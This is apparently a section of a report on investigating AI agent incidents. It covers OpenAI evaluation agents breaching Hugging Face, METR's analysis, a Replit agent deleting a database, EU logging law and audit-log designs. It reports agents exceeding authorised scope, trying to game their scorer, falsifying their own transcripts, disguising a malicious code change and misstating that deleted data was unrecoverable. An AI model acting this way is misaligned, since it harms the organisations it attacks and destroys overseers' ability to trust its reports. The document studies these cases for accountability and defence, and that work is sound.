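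The company first tried to do this with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because logs of an attack closely resemble an attack. It then used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. Any deployer that expects to use an AI to read its logs after an incident should check beforehand that the AI will read them.

Investigators could tell from the log that an autonomous agent system was behind the intrusion and that it seemed to be built on software for security research. They couldn't tell which model was choosing the actions or who was running the system, and Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police without a suspect. The names in its access logs probably didn't help much either, because the agents were using real Hugging Face users' credentials and a log entry would normally have pointed to one of those users.

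Hugging Face could only infer a motive from the agents' behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautiously mapping out what it could do. That is a sensible reading of the log, but a criminal preparing a later theft might also have explored cautiously, and a list of commands would not show the difference.

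### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own software, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual calls from accounts connected with the package server. The calls came from the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, this alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the break-in.

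The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. These three matches were enough to show that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

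This was matching by content, as an investigator might do with Harlow Paper's account number. It took nine days from the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems, and the two companies had to talk to each other to do it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI went public about the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face.

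OpenAI's description of the models changed too. In July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The August report says the second was a research model for internal use, which OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it as having missed some signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI's own chronology bears this out:

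- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package server had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

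The logs had recorded the warning signs, and people had read some of them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. It also says its current system for monitoring reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. In July, OpenAI monitored reasoning text mainly for staff who used coding agents, and much less for research tests like this one.

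### The material METR was given

OpenAI then let outsiders look at its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two of its own staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They received:

- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning text, many of them millions of tokens long;
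- about 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files;
- answers from nine OpenAI researchers;
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, at a cost that METR puts at roughly $400,000.

From this, METR worked out that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR couldn't have worked out either figure from Hugging Face's log of the same events, since most of the planning happened inside OpenAI.

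The first set of about 285 transcripts was misleadingly small. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested the set by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. METR could then trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

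Before METR had the missing transcripts, it thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of some project. It learned from the fuller set that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, one of whose successors had coordinated hundreds of others, and that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. An auditor who receives a provider's selection of relevant sessions should probably run the same test, by picking random actions recorded in another system and checking how many of them the selection explains.

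Even these transcripts did not record when individual actions happened. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and filled in the gaps. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions so that METR could check the method.

Some activity involved no model call. In one case, a small program that an agent had left running posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. METR thinks the end of that transcript is probably missing, but the agent may also have finished while its program kept running. A complete transcript would contain the command that started such a program but might not record what the program did later.

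METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. It also allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning text in that version, while METR's private report had over a hundred. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it, but outsiders can't check this because they can't read the transcripts.

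An ordinary deployer has nothing close to this access. The session exports that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to businesses leave out reasoning text, and customers can't question the provider's researchers. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what is possible with nearly full records. Most victims could expect to be closer to Hugging Face's position in mid-July, when it had a detailed list of actions but no idea who was behind them.

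### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August, and they don't quite agree about the agents' motive. OpenAI's report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that most of them were trying to learn the workings of the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed.

According to METR, some of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the program through the weakness the agent is told to use. Agents with impossible tasks found the message board and within hours worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But METR says they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, and that they hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer made its decision.

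As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed. If so, a false belief led to much of the attack, and no log at Hugging Face could have recorded that belief.

To measure motives, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason each agent gave, which could be more than one.

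| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

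The numbers alone are weak support for METR's view, since nearly every agent had both motives. Much stronger evidence is that the agents already had a way to produce the flag, so they didn't need to steal an answer, although they might still have wanted a solution that looked legitimate. Reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model, but here it fits what the agents did. They also experimented on the scorer, sometimes at the risk of failing their own tasks. METR's account seems more likely than OpenAI's, though probably not by enough to call OpenAI's wrong.

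After the incident, OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so neither METR nor anyone else outside the company could settle the question with a replay test. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

Some of OpenAI's evidence about causes didn't depend on the agents' explanations. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that had been solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. Both patterns support the idea that agents looked for a way around their tasks after failing for a long time, but neither can show why a particular agent joined.

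After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure it should leave alone. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This comparison resembles replaying the sub-agent's decision with a narrower instruction. The result suggests that an investigator who had the agents' conversations but not their standing instructions would have missed an important part of the explanation.

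METR calls its answers preliminary and is less sure of them than it would be with an incident small enough for people to read through. Sol made mistakes that METR didn't catch for some time, including missing a large amount of data for one chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were Sol, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled it.

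### Who had authorised them

The reasoning text is clearer about authority. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

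A sentence like that would be very valuable to Dana's employer, because it would show whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or understood them and went ahead. At Hugging Face, the credentials worked, but OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only one specified weakness, and its own records contained those instructions.

On the message board, the agents built up a kind of authority among themselves by assigning each other work, claiming ownership of shared tools and vetoing each other's plans. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinator. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated these messages as real instructions.

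At first, anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that the same agent had written two messages, but the delegation record didn't lead back to a person, because no person had given the agent any authority to pass on. At least one agent also acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

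### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to change them. Some succeeded by interfering with the software that ran their commands. The transcript then recorded one command while the computer ran another or returned a made-up result. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

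All the cases of falsification METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agent's preparations were visible in its transcript. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but it acknowledges that good falsification would be hard to find. Agents also tried to delete earlier parts of their transcripts but, as far as METR could tell, failed.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR says the agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI means only that the graders and monitors weren't deceived. METR's claim is hard to dismiss because it gives a specific example, in which the transcript shows a command printing a different word from the one it should have printed.

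An agent can falsify its own transcript, so an investigator should check any important action against the logs of the system where it happened. Hugging Face's logs provided that check for some of OpenAI's findings.

The agents don't seem to have disguised their reasoning text. METR searched for plans to do so and found none, perhaps because the agents didn't expect the scorer to read it. A model that expects an auditor to read its reasoning might disguise it.

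The agents were less honest in the records they left at Hugging Face. One agent submitted a malicious change to the company's private code and described it as temporary network diagnostics. An employee who looked up the reason for the change would have found a plausible but false one. METR's analysis agent summarised this episode without making clear that the description was deceptive.

According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

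### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's evaluations

Two other incidents took longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

This time the developer, OpenAI, had to tell the victim, whereas Hugging Face had found its intruder by itself. OpenAI may have found the visit while searching the reasoning text and outputs of millions of past runs for behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack. That search was under way by late August, but the dates don't establish whether it led to the discovery.

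A delay that long can leave the affected organisation unable to check the developer's account of what the agent opened and read. An organisation that kept sign-in logs for only 30 days would have lost its entries for 18 June by the middle of July, before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. It would then have to accept the developer's account or look for traces in records that are kept longer.

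On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the evaluations went back to April, so the earliest took place at least three months before the disclosure. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's announcement, but it doesn't prove it.

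Explaining an incident caused by a misconfigured test requires a record other than the agent's transcript. The transcript might contain a genuine instruction to attack a target, and the agent might have followed it. To learn why a real company was harmed, an investigator would have to compare the target the testers intended with the one the agent could reach. That information is in the test's settings, and someone must have saved the version in use at the time.

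### The Replit agent's account of itself

The case closest to an ordinary customer's experience happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted his production database, which held the live data, including records of more than a thousand executives and companies.

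Lemkin noticed this himself in the product, and there was only one agent to suspect. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run the command without permission, that it had panicked after seeing empty results from the database, and that the deletion couldn't be undone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted the data, as it had admitted, and called the deletion unacceptable. But the agent was wrong that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored it using Replit's function for returning to an earlier version. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or given up on it.

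The explanation is harder to judge. The agent wrote it after the event, in answer to a question, and "panicked" is what a person might say in that position. The empty results may have contributed to the deletion. A saved copy of the model's input just before the command would show whether they were there, but a replay test would be needed to investigate whether they led to the deletion.

Lemkin's instruction not to change anything was in his conversation with the agent, so there was little doubt about what he had authorised. But the agent had working access to the live database, and nothing enforced the instruction. Masad said afterwards that Replit would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones, which would have stopped the command whatever the agent's reasons.

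## What laws, draft standards and prototypes would add

Hugging Face, OpenAI and Lemkin had to investigate with whatever records already existed. The EU's AI Act will require some record-keeping, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Neither law mentions reasoning text or delegation paths, but researchers have designed logs with fields for an agent's reasons and its authority.

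### Duties to log, to keep and to explain

The AI Act's logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. An agent that handles suppliers' invoices probably isn't high-risk, but if Dana's employer also used an agent to rank job applicants, that one probably would be.

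According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, except for certain biometric systems. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The required fields don't include who requested the search.

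The second duty is to keep the logs. It applies to providers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*) and to deployers, who must keep logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep only the logs under their control. "Provider" has a different meaning here, which includes a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). So if Dana's employer built the hiring agent on OpenAI's API, the employer could be both provider and deployer. It would have to keep its own software's logs, but probably not a copy that only OpenAI could read.

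Several of the default retention periods described above are shorter than six months. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, and a regulator could well decide that a customer who can download them controls them. Even Purview's standard 180 days would fall a few days short, because six months is at least 181 days.

The third duty is to explain a decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies to decisions based on most of the systems in Annex III. A rejected applicant might learn that the agent scored every application, that a manager interviewed only the top ten, and that the score depended mainly on experience. But Article 12 doesn't specifically require the log to contain evidence of what the score depended on, so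 a company could keep its logs correctly and still have to guess at that part of the explanation.

### Dates after the Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the logging and retention duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered through EU product-safety law, such as AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

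Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces a rule that covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that puts its hiring agent into use in November 2027 might avoid the logging duty for years, but most agents change so often that the exemption may not last.

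Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk. So it is unclear whether an applicant could use the right before December 2027.

### The €10 phone contract

A case about the GDPR's right to an explanation has already reached the EU's highest court. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the check worked. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, and a second court asked the EU judges what the company had to do in practice.

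The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22, 2025) that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer should be able to understand which of her data it used and how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

That standard comes closer than anything in the AI Act to requiring an account of what caused a decision. An employer that had saved the hiring agent's context could replay it with one fact about the applicant changed, which would give direct evidence of how much that fact mattered. Handing over a long transcript, with or without reasoning text, probably wouldn't satisfy the Court.

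Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes closed proceedings as the way to handle explanations that involve trade secrets. Courts could treat withheld reasoning text similarly, letting a judge read it without showing it to the customer or competitors. This would extend the ruling, which was about credit scoring.

The GDPR's right belongs to the person whose data the company used. Dana's employer couldn't use it to get records from its model provider, and Harlow Paper, as a company, couldn't use it either. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a version of the right.

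| Duty | Who must act | Starts | Reasoning text | Delegation path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log events (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Not required |
| Keep logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Same | Not required | Not required |
| Explain a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | August 2026, but uncertain in practice | Not required | Not required |
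| Explain an automated decision (GDPR) | Company responsible for the decision | Already applies | Not required | Not required |

### A log with fields for reasons

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026), who work for Oracle's cloud business, propose a log that would record much more than these laws require. Their design, the Agent Execution Record, grew out of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. At each step, the agent must fill in three fields: its intent, its observation (what it concluded from the result) and its inference (what it will do as a consequence). The software also writes a separate file, once at the start, that records whose authority the agent has.

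For Dana's invoice, a simplified and invented record might contain:

```
authority
  delegated by:  dana
  mechanism:     finance-agent-role
  permissions:   mailbox:read, suppliers:write
  chain:         dana > assistant > sub-agent

step 1
  intent:        Find out what is holding up payment
  tool call:     search mailbox, "Harlow Paper"
  observation:   Harlow Paper has moved banks
  inference:     The old account number is the obstacle. Replace it

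step 2
  intent:        Update the supplier's bank details
  tool call:     update supplier, account number ...4471
  observation:   The accounting system accepted the change
  inference:     The invoice can be paid. Report back
```

Step 1 would show an investigator exactly where the sub-agent started treating the sender's claim as fact. In the email, the sender only claimed that Harlow Paper had moved banks, but the observation records the move as a fact.

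The design also saves each version of the agent's plan and the step that caused each change. At the end, the agent gives its conclusion, a confidence score, the supporting steps and the explanations it rejected. Another field lists the documents the software gave the model, not everything the agent could have searched.

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably recover these reasons afterwards from ordinary saved data. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks a component called the listener. The tool call is the same whether the agent is working through each layer of the system in order or has noticed the code "TNS" in an error message. A researcher could search the model's replies for an explanation, but the model may not have given one, or may have made one up afterwards, and the wording would vary from run to run.

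This is a good argument for consistent fields but a weak one for trusting their contents, because the same model fills them in and can rationalise there as easily as in an ordinary reply. The main benefit is that a company can compare thousands of runs. Dana's employer could check how often its agents had changed bank details after reading an external email, and perhaps discover the problem before a payment went missing.

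The authority fields record less than they appear to when an agent starts other agents. The paper's example chain runs from an automatic trigger to a team and then to a single agent, and includes no individual person. Vispute and Kadam leave cases with several agents to future work, in which a larger record would join the separate ones. The three-part chain in the invented record therefore extends their design, and it would still omit the assistant's broad order to the sub-agent unless somebody added a field for it.

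By default, the software keeps 50 records and deletes them after 14 days unless someone marks them for keeping. The record of a change made on 7 October would be gone by 21 October, more than two weeks before Harlow Paper complained.

### Checking the agent's own report

An agent could fill in these fields wrongly, by accident or on purpose. Vispute and Kadam therefore add three interceptors that record what the agent does without relying on its report. One sits between the agent and its connectors and copies every request and reply. Another logs each command the agent runs, and a third watches for files that the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but, according to the paper, can't alter them.

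After each session, a program compares the agent's record with the interceptors' logs. It looks for actions the agent left out or invented, and for differences in the tool's name or the values sent. It then scores the record's fidelity from 0 to 1. In Vispute and Kadam's deployment, an agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region when it had requested Ashburn. An investigator with only the agent's report would have believed that Montreal was clear.

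A check like this might have caught some of the altered transcripts that METR found after the Hugging Face attack. In those transcripts, the recorded command differed from the one the computer ran. But the agents involved had strong reasons to interfere and were good at it, so the claim that an agent can't disable the interceptors needs testing against a capable agent. Logs can also miss actions without any interference. If an agent runs a Python script that contacts fifty websites, the command log may contain only the line that started the script. The first interceptor wraps connectors that run on the same machine as the agent, so an online accounting connector would need a different interceptor.

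The interceptors can't check the intent or the inference either. They could confirm that the sub-agent searched the mailbox and sent the number ending 4471, but not whether the email, the assistant's wording or something else led it to do so. They also don't check the authority chain.

No published results show how well any of this works. Vispute and Kadam plan to have experts rate 50 sampled steps and to measure how often the agent's report matches what the interceptors recorded. They also plan to rerun 50 past incidents with a different prompt, using the recorded tool results so that the reruns don't touch live systems.

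### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach and works out what the record must contain. It represents the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where each part depends on one property of the record.

| Part | Property of the record | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the action | Action recoverability | The sub-agent replaced one account number with another |
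| *c*, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Whether there were earlier attempts, refusals or approvals |
| *ν*, the policy verdict | Policy checkability | Whether the change followed the company's rules |
| *r*, responsibility | Responsibility attribution | The chain from Dana through both agents to the connector |
| *σ*, integrity | Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have edited the record |

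Each property has its own measures. For the first property, Nian and colleagues use two: the share of important actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each of those actions. Suppose an auditor needs the time, tool, values and result of each tool call. A log that lists both of the sub-agent's tool calls but omits the values would score 100% on the first measure and 75% on the second. Elastic's list of fields for OpenAI's custom agents has this problem, since it includes a connector's name and action but not the values sent.

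The most useful part of the framework is probably its treatment of rules. Checking a rule against the record can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the answer undetermined. Nian and colleagues prove that the answer is always undetermined if the rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains. For example, Dana's company requires a second employee to confirm new bank details by phone. If no system has a field for that call, the company can't tell from its records whether anyone followed the rule, even if it keeps every prompt, token and trace for ten years. So a company should write down its most important rules first and then check that its logs have the fields to test them.

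The framework covers only rules that a machine can check. A log could show whether someone confirmed the number, but not whether it was reasonable for the sub-agent to trust the email.

### What the experiments measured

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they built themselves.

Nian and colleagues first scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic faults are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan measured security rather than logging. Only 134 of the findings were in its highest confidence tier. The scan also didn't include commercial products, so it provides little evidence about them.

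The second tool, Aegis, sits between the model and its tools. It examines each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record of the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers chose and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% took less than about 23 milliseconds. A model usually takes at least a second to reply, so speed isn't a good reason to go without such records. (The delay is for the software's decision. If a person has to approve the call, it takes as long as the person does.)

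Aegis checks the values that the agent sends for signs of danger. In Dana's case, these were a supplier's name and an ordinary account number, so Aegis would probably have allowed the change unless the company had set a rule about bank details. Its records also identify the agent that made the call but only partly cover the chain behind it, so they could name the sub-agent and leave out the assistant.

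The third experiment tested a method for recovering which agent wrote what after the logs are gone. A language model chooses each word according to probabilities, and the method shifts those probabilities slightly, using a different secret key for each agent. Readers don't notice the change, but an auditor with the keys can test which agent probably wrote each passage. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. It also did well at recovering the order of the agents' passages.

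In a harder test with all the agents' identifiers removed, attribution accuracy fell to 21% to 24%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The methods that Nian and colleagues used for comparison scored 0 to 4%, which is worse than random, so the measure is presumably stricter than just picking the right agent. Even so, a method that is right about a quarter of the time can give an investigator leads but is much too weak to assign blame.

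This method wouldn't help with Harlow Paper's account. A customer who rents a model normally can't add the signal, because it must be added while the model is generating the text, and too few digits remain in the accounting system to carry it. The method also identifies who wrote a passage, which doesn't establish who had authority to act on it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't done a complete audit of a deployed system. Nobody has yet shown that auditors reach the right answer more often with either design than with ordinary logs. This would be fairly easy to test by staging twenty incidents with known causes and giving two groups of auditors different records of them.

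### Provenance graphs and a common format

Another approach is to record how people, actions and data are related, as the web standard PROV does. It has separate terms for things such as an email, activities such as a tool call, and the people or software responsible for them. It can record that an activity used one thing and produced another, and that one person or program acted on behalf of another. Vispute and Kadam describe PROV-AGENT as an extension of PROV that traces AI agents' work in scientific projects.

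A PROV-style graph of Dana's invoice could link the new account number to the tool call, the tool call to the email, and the sub-agent, through the assistant, to Dana. This would combine the two maps that Surapani and colleagues recommend, one of authority and one of information, in a single record. Like a transcript, the graph wouldn't show how much the email mattered. It would also have to include the assistant's instruction. Vispute and Kadam rate models of this kind as covering both authority and structured reasons only in part.

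All these designs would be more useful if different companies' products wrote their records the same way. Two proposals to the IETF describe an Agent Audit Trail and an auditing architecture. As with the token drafts, a company should check the IETF's site to see whether a working group has adopted either proposal before building its logs around one.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

An honest record of Dana's morning is of little use if an administrator can quietly change it later. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on its own text and on the fingerprint before it:

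*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*e*₂, *h*₁), *h*₃ = H(*e*₃, *h*₂)

Here *e* is an entry, *h* is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened. Real ones from SHA-256, the function Aegis uses, have 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:13:40, assistant starts sub-agent | None | 8c1e |
| 2 | 09:14:07, sub-agent sends account number ...4471 | 8c1e | 52fa |
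| 3 | 09:14:09, accounting system reports success | 52fa | d07b |

Suppose an administrator edits the second entry so that it ends in 8820. Its fingerprint changes from 52fa to, say, c9e0. The third entry still contains 52fa, so anyone who checks the chain will find that the fingerprints don't match.

A careful administrator would recalculate the third fingerprint as well. The chain would then be consistent again, but it would no longer end in d07b. The edit is detectable only if somebody else has a copy of d07b. Dana's employer could send the latest fingerprint to its outside auditors every evening, which would cost almost nothing and wouldn't reveal the log's contents.

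A digital signature gives a similar assurance without a daily message. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Nian and colleagues put signed records at the top of a four-level scale, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and logs with no protection. But an administrator who has the private key can change an entry and sign it again, so the key should belong to someone who has no reason to edit the log.

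Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the sub-agent's software falsely recorded that Dana had confirmed the number by phone, the chain would preserve that entry unchanged. Some of the agents METR studied changed a command's output before it reached the transcript, and a signature on that transcript would still have been valid.

The chain doesn't show that the log is complete either. The three entries above omit the mailbox search, yet the fingerprints match, because the software can only link the entries it writes. Someone could also delete the third entry without breaking the chain, and nobody would notice unless an outsider knew that it should end in d07b. An investigator can find missing events only by comparing the log with another record, such as the accounting system's or an interceptor's.

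### Secrets, staff and storage

Fuller records create privacy and security risks. A saved copy of the sub-agent's context would include every email that the search returned, which might include a colleague's medical news or a password. An attacker who stole the archive would get, in one place, material that had been spread across many mailboxes. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they keep, and the AI Act allows data protection law to override its six-month minimum for keeping logs.

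Nian and colleagues reply that companies can record selectively, redact or encrypt what they keep, or store a fingerprint in place of the text. Vispute and Kadam let each company decide whether to save raw material and which fields to redact. If the employer kept a fingerprint, it could delete the email and still check any surviving copy against the fingerprint. But the fingerprint alone wouldn't let anyone read or replay the email. A short value, such as an account number, could also be worked out by trying every possibility, unless the software had mixed in random text. Nian and colleagues admit they haven't established which of these methods protect privacy and still leave enough for an audit.

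An agent's logs also record what its users do. Dana's record would show when she started work, how she phrased her requests and how often she had to ask twice, and a manager could easily use it to judge her performance. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This doesn't stop the employer from reading the logs, and it probably wouldn't cover an invoice assistant. Keeping the text sealed until someone opened an investigation, and recording everyone who read it, would protect workers better. Staff who fear the log may also move their work to a personal account, where the employer would have no record of it.

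Storage seems to be the weakest objection for office work. Vispute and Kadam estimate that their record of a ten-step task would take 25 to 130 KB, compared with about 560 KB for a common way of saving an agent's full state. They call the estimate preliminary and haven't measured it on real tasks. Even at 560 KB per task, 300 tasks a day would add up to only about 61 GB a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Agents that work for days, such as those at OpenAI whose transcripts ran to millions of tokens, would need more storage. For most companies, protecting the archive will probably cost more than storing it.

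### Reasons that look more reliable than they are

A field labelled "inference" could also mislead people. Vispute and Kadam warn that an agent may rationalise, or fill the field with plausible text that means little. They nevertheless argue that imperfect reasons are much more useful than none, that doctors' notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported, and that researchers can test the fields only once they exist.

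The last reply is convincing, but the comparison with doctors is less so, because a doctor can answer questions under oath and lose a licence for lying. In the invented record, every field in step 1 fits what the sub-agent found, but none mentions the assistant's broad order, which mattered a lot in the invented replay. An auditor who relied on the record would blame the email and leave the order unchanged. The software should therefore label these fields as the agent's own account and keep the context next to them.

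### Whether blocking matters more

Nian and colleagues argue that a company needs a record of the actions it allowed and of any person who overrode a block, even though some people would rather spend the money on blocking bad actions. They agree that blocking is important. They also argue that audits will still be necessary if models behave better, because failures can come from a changed service, a faulty tool or a hasty approval.

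Dana's employer should probably prioritize blocking over logging. A rule that held every change of bank details until someone phoned the supplier would have protected the money, while even the most detailed log would only have helped explain the loss. The same is true of the Replit case.

But the employer can do both, because software that can hold a tool call can also record it. In Aegis, the two steps together took about 8 milliseconds. The records would also help the employer write better rules. If they showed that staff had approved 200 held changes in a row, each within two seconds, the employer would know that nobody was phoning the suppliers.
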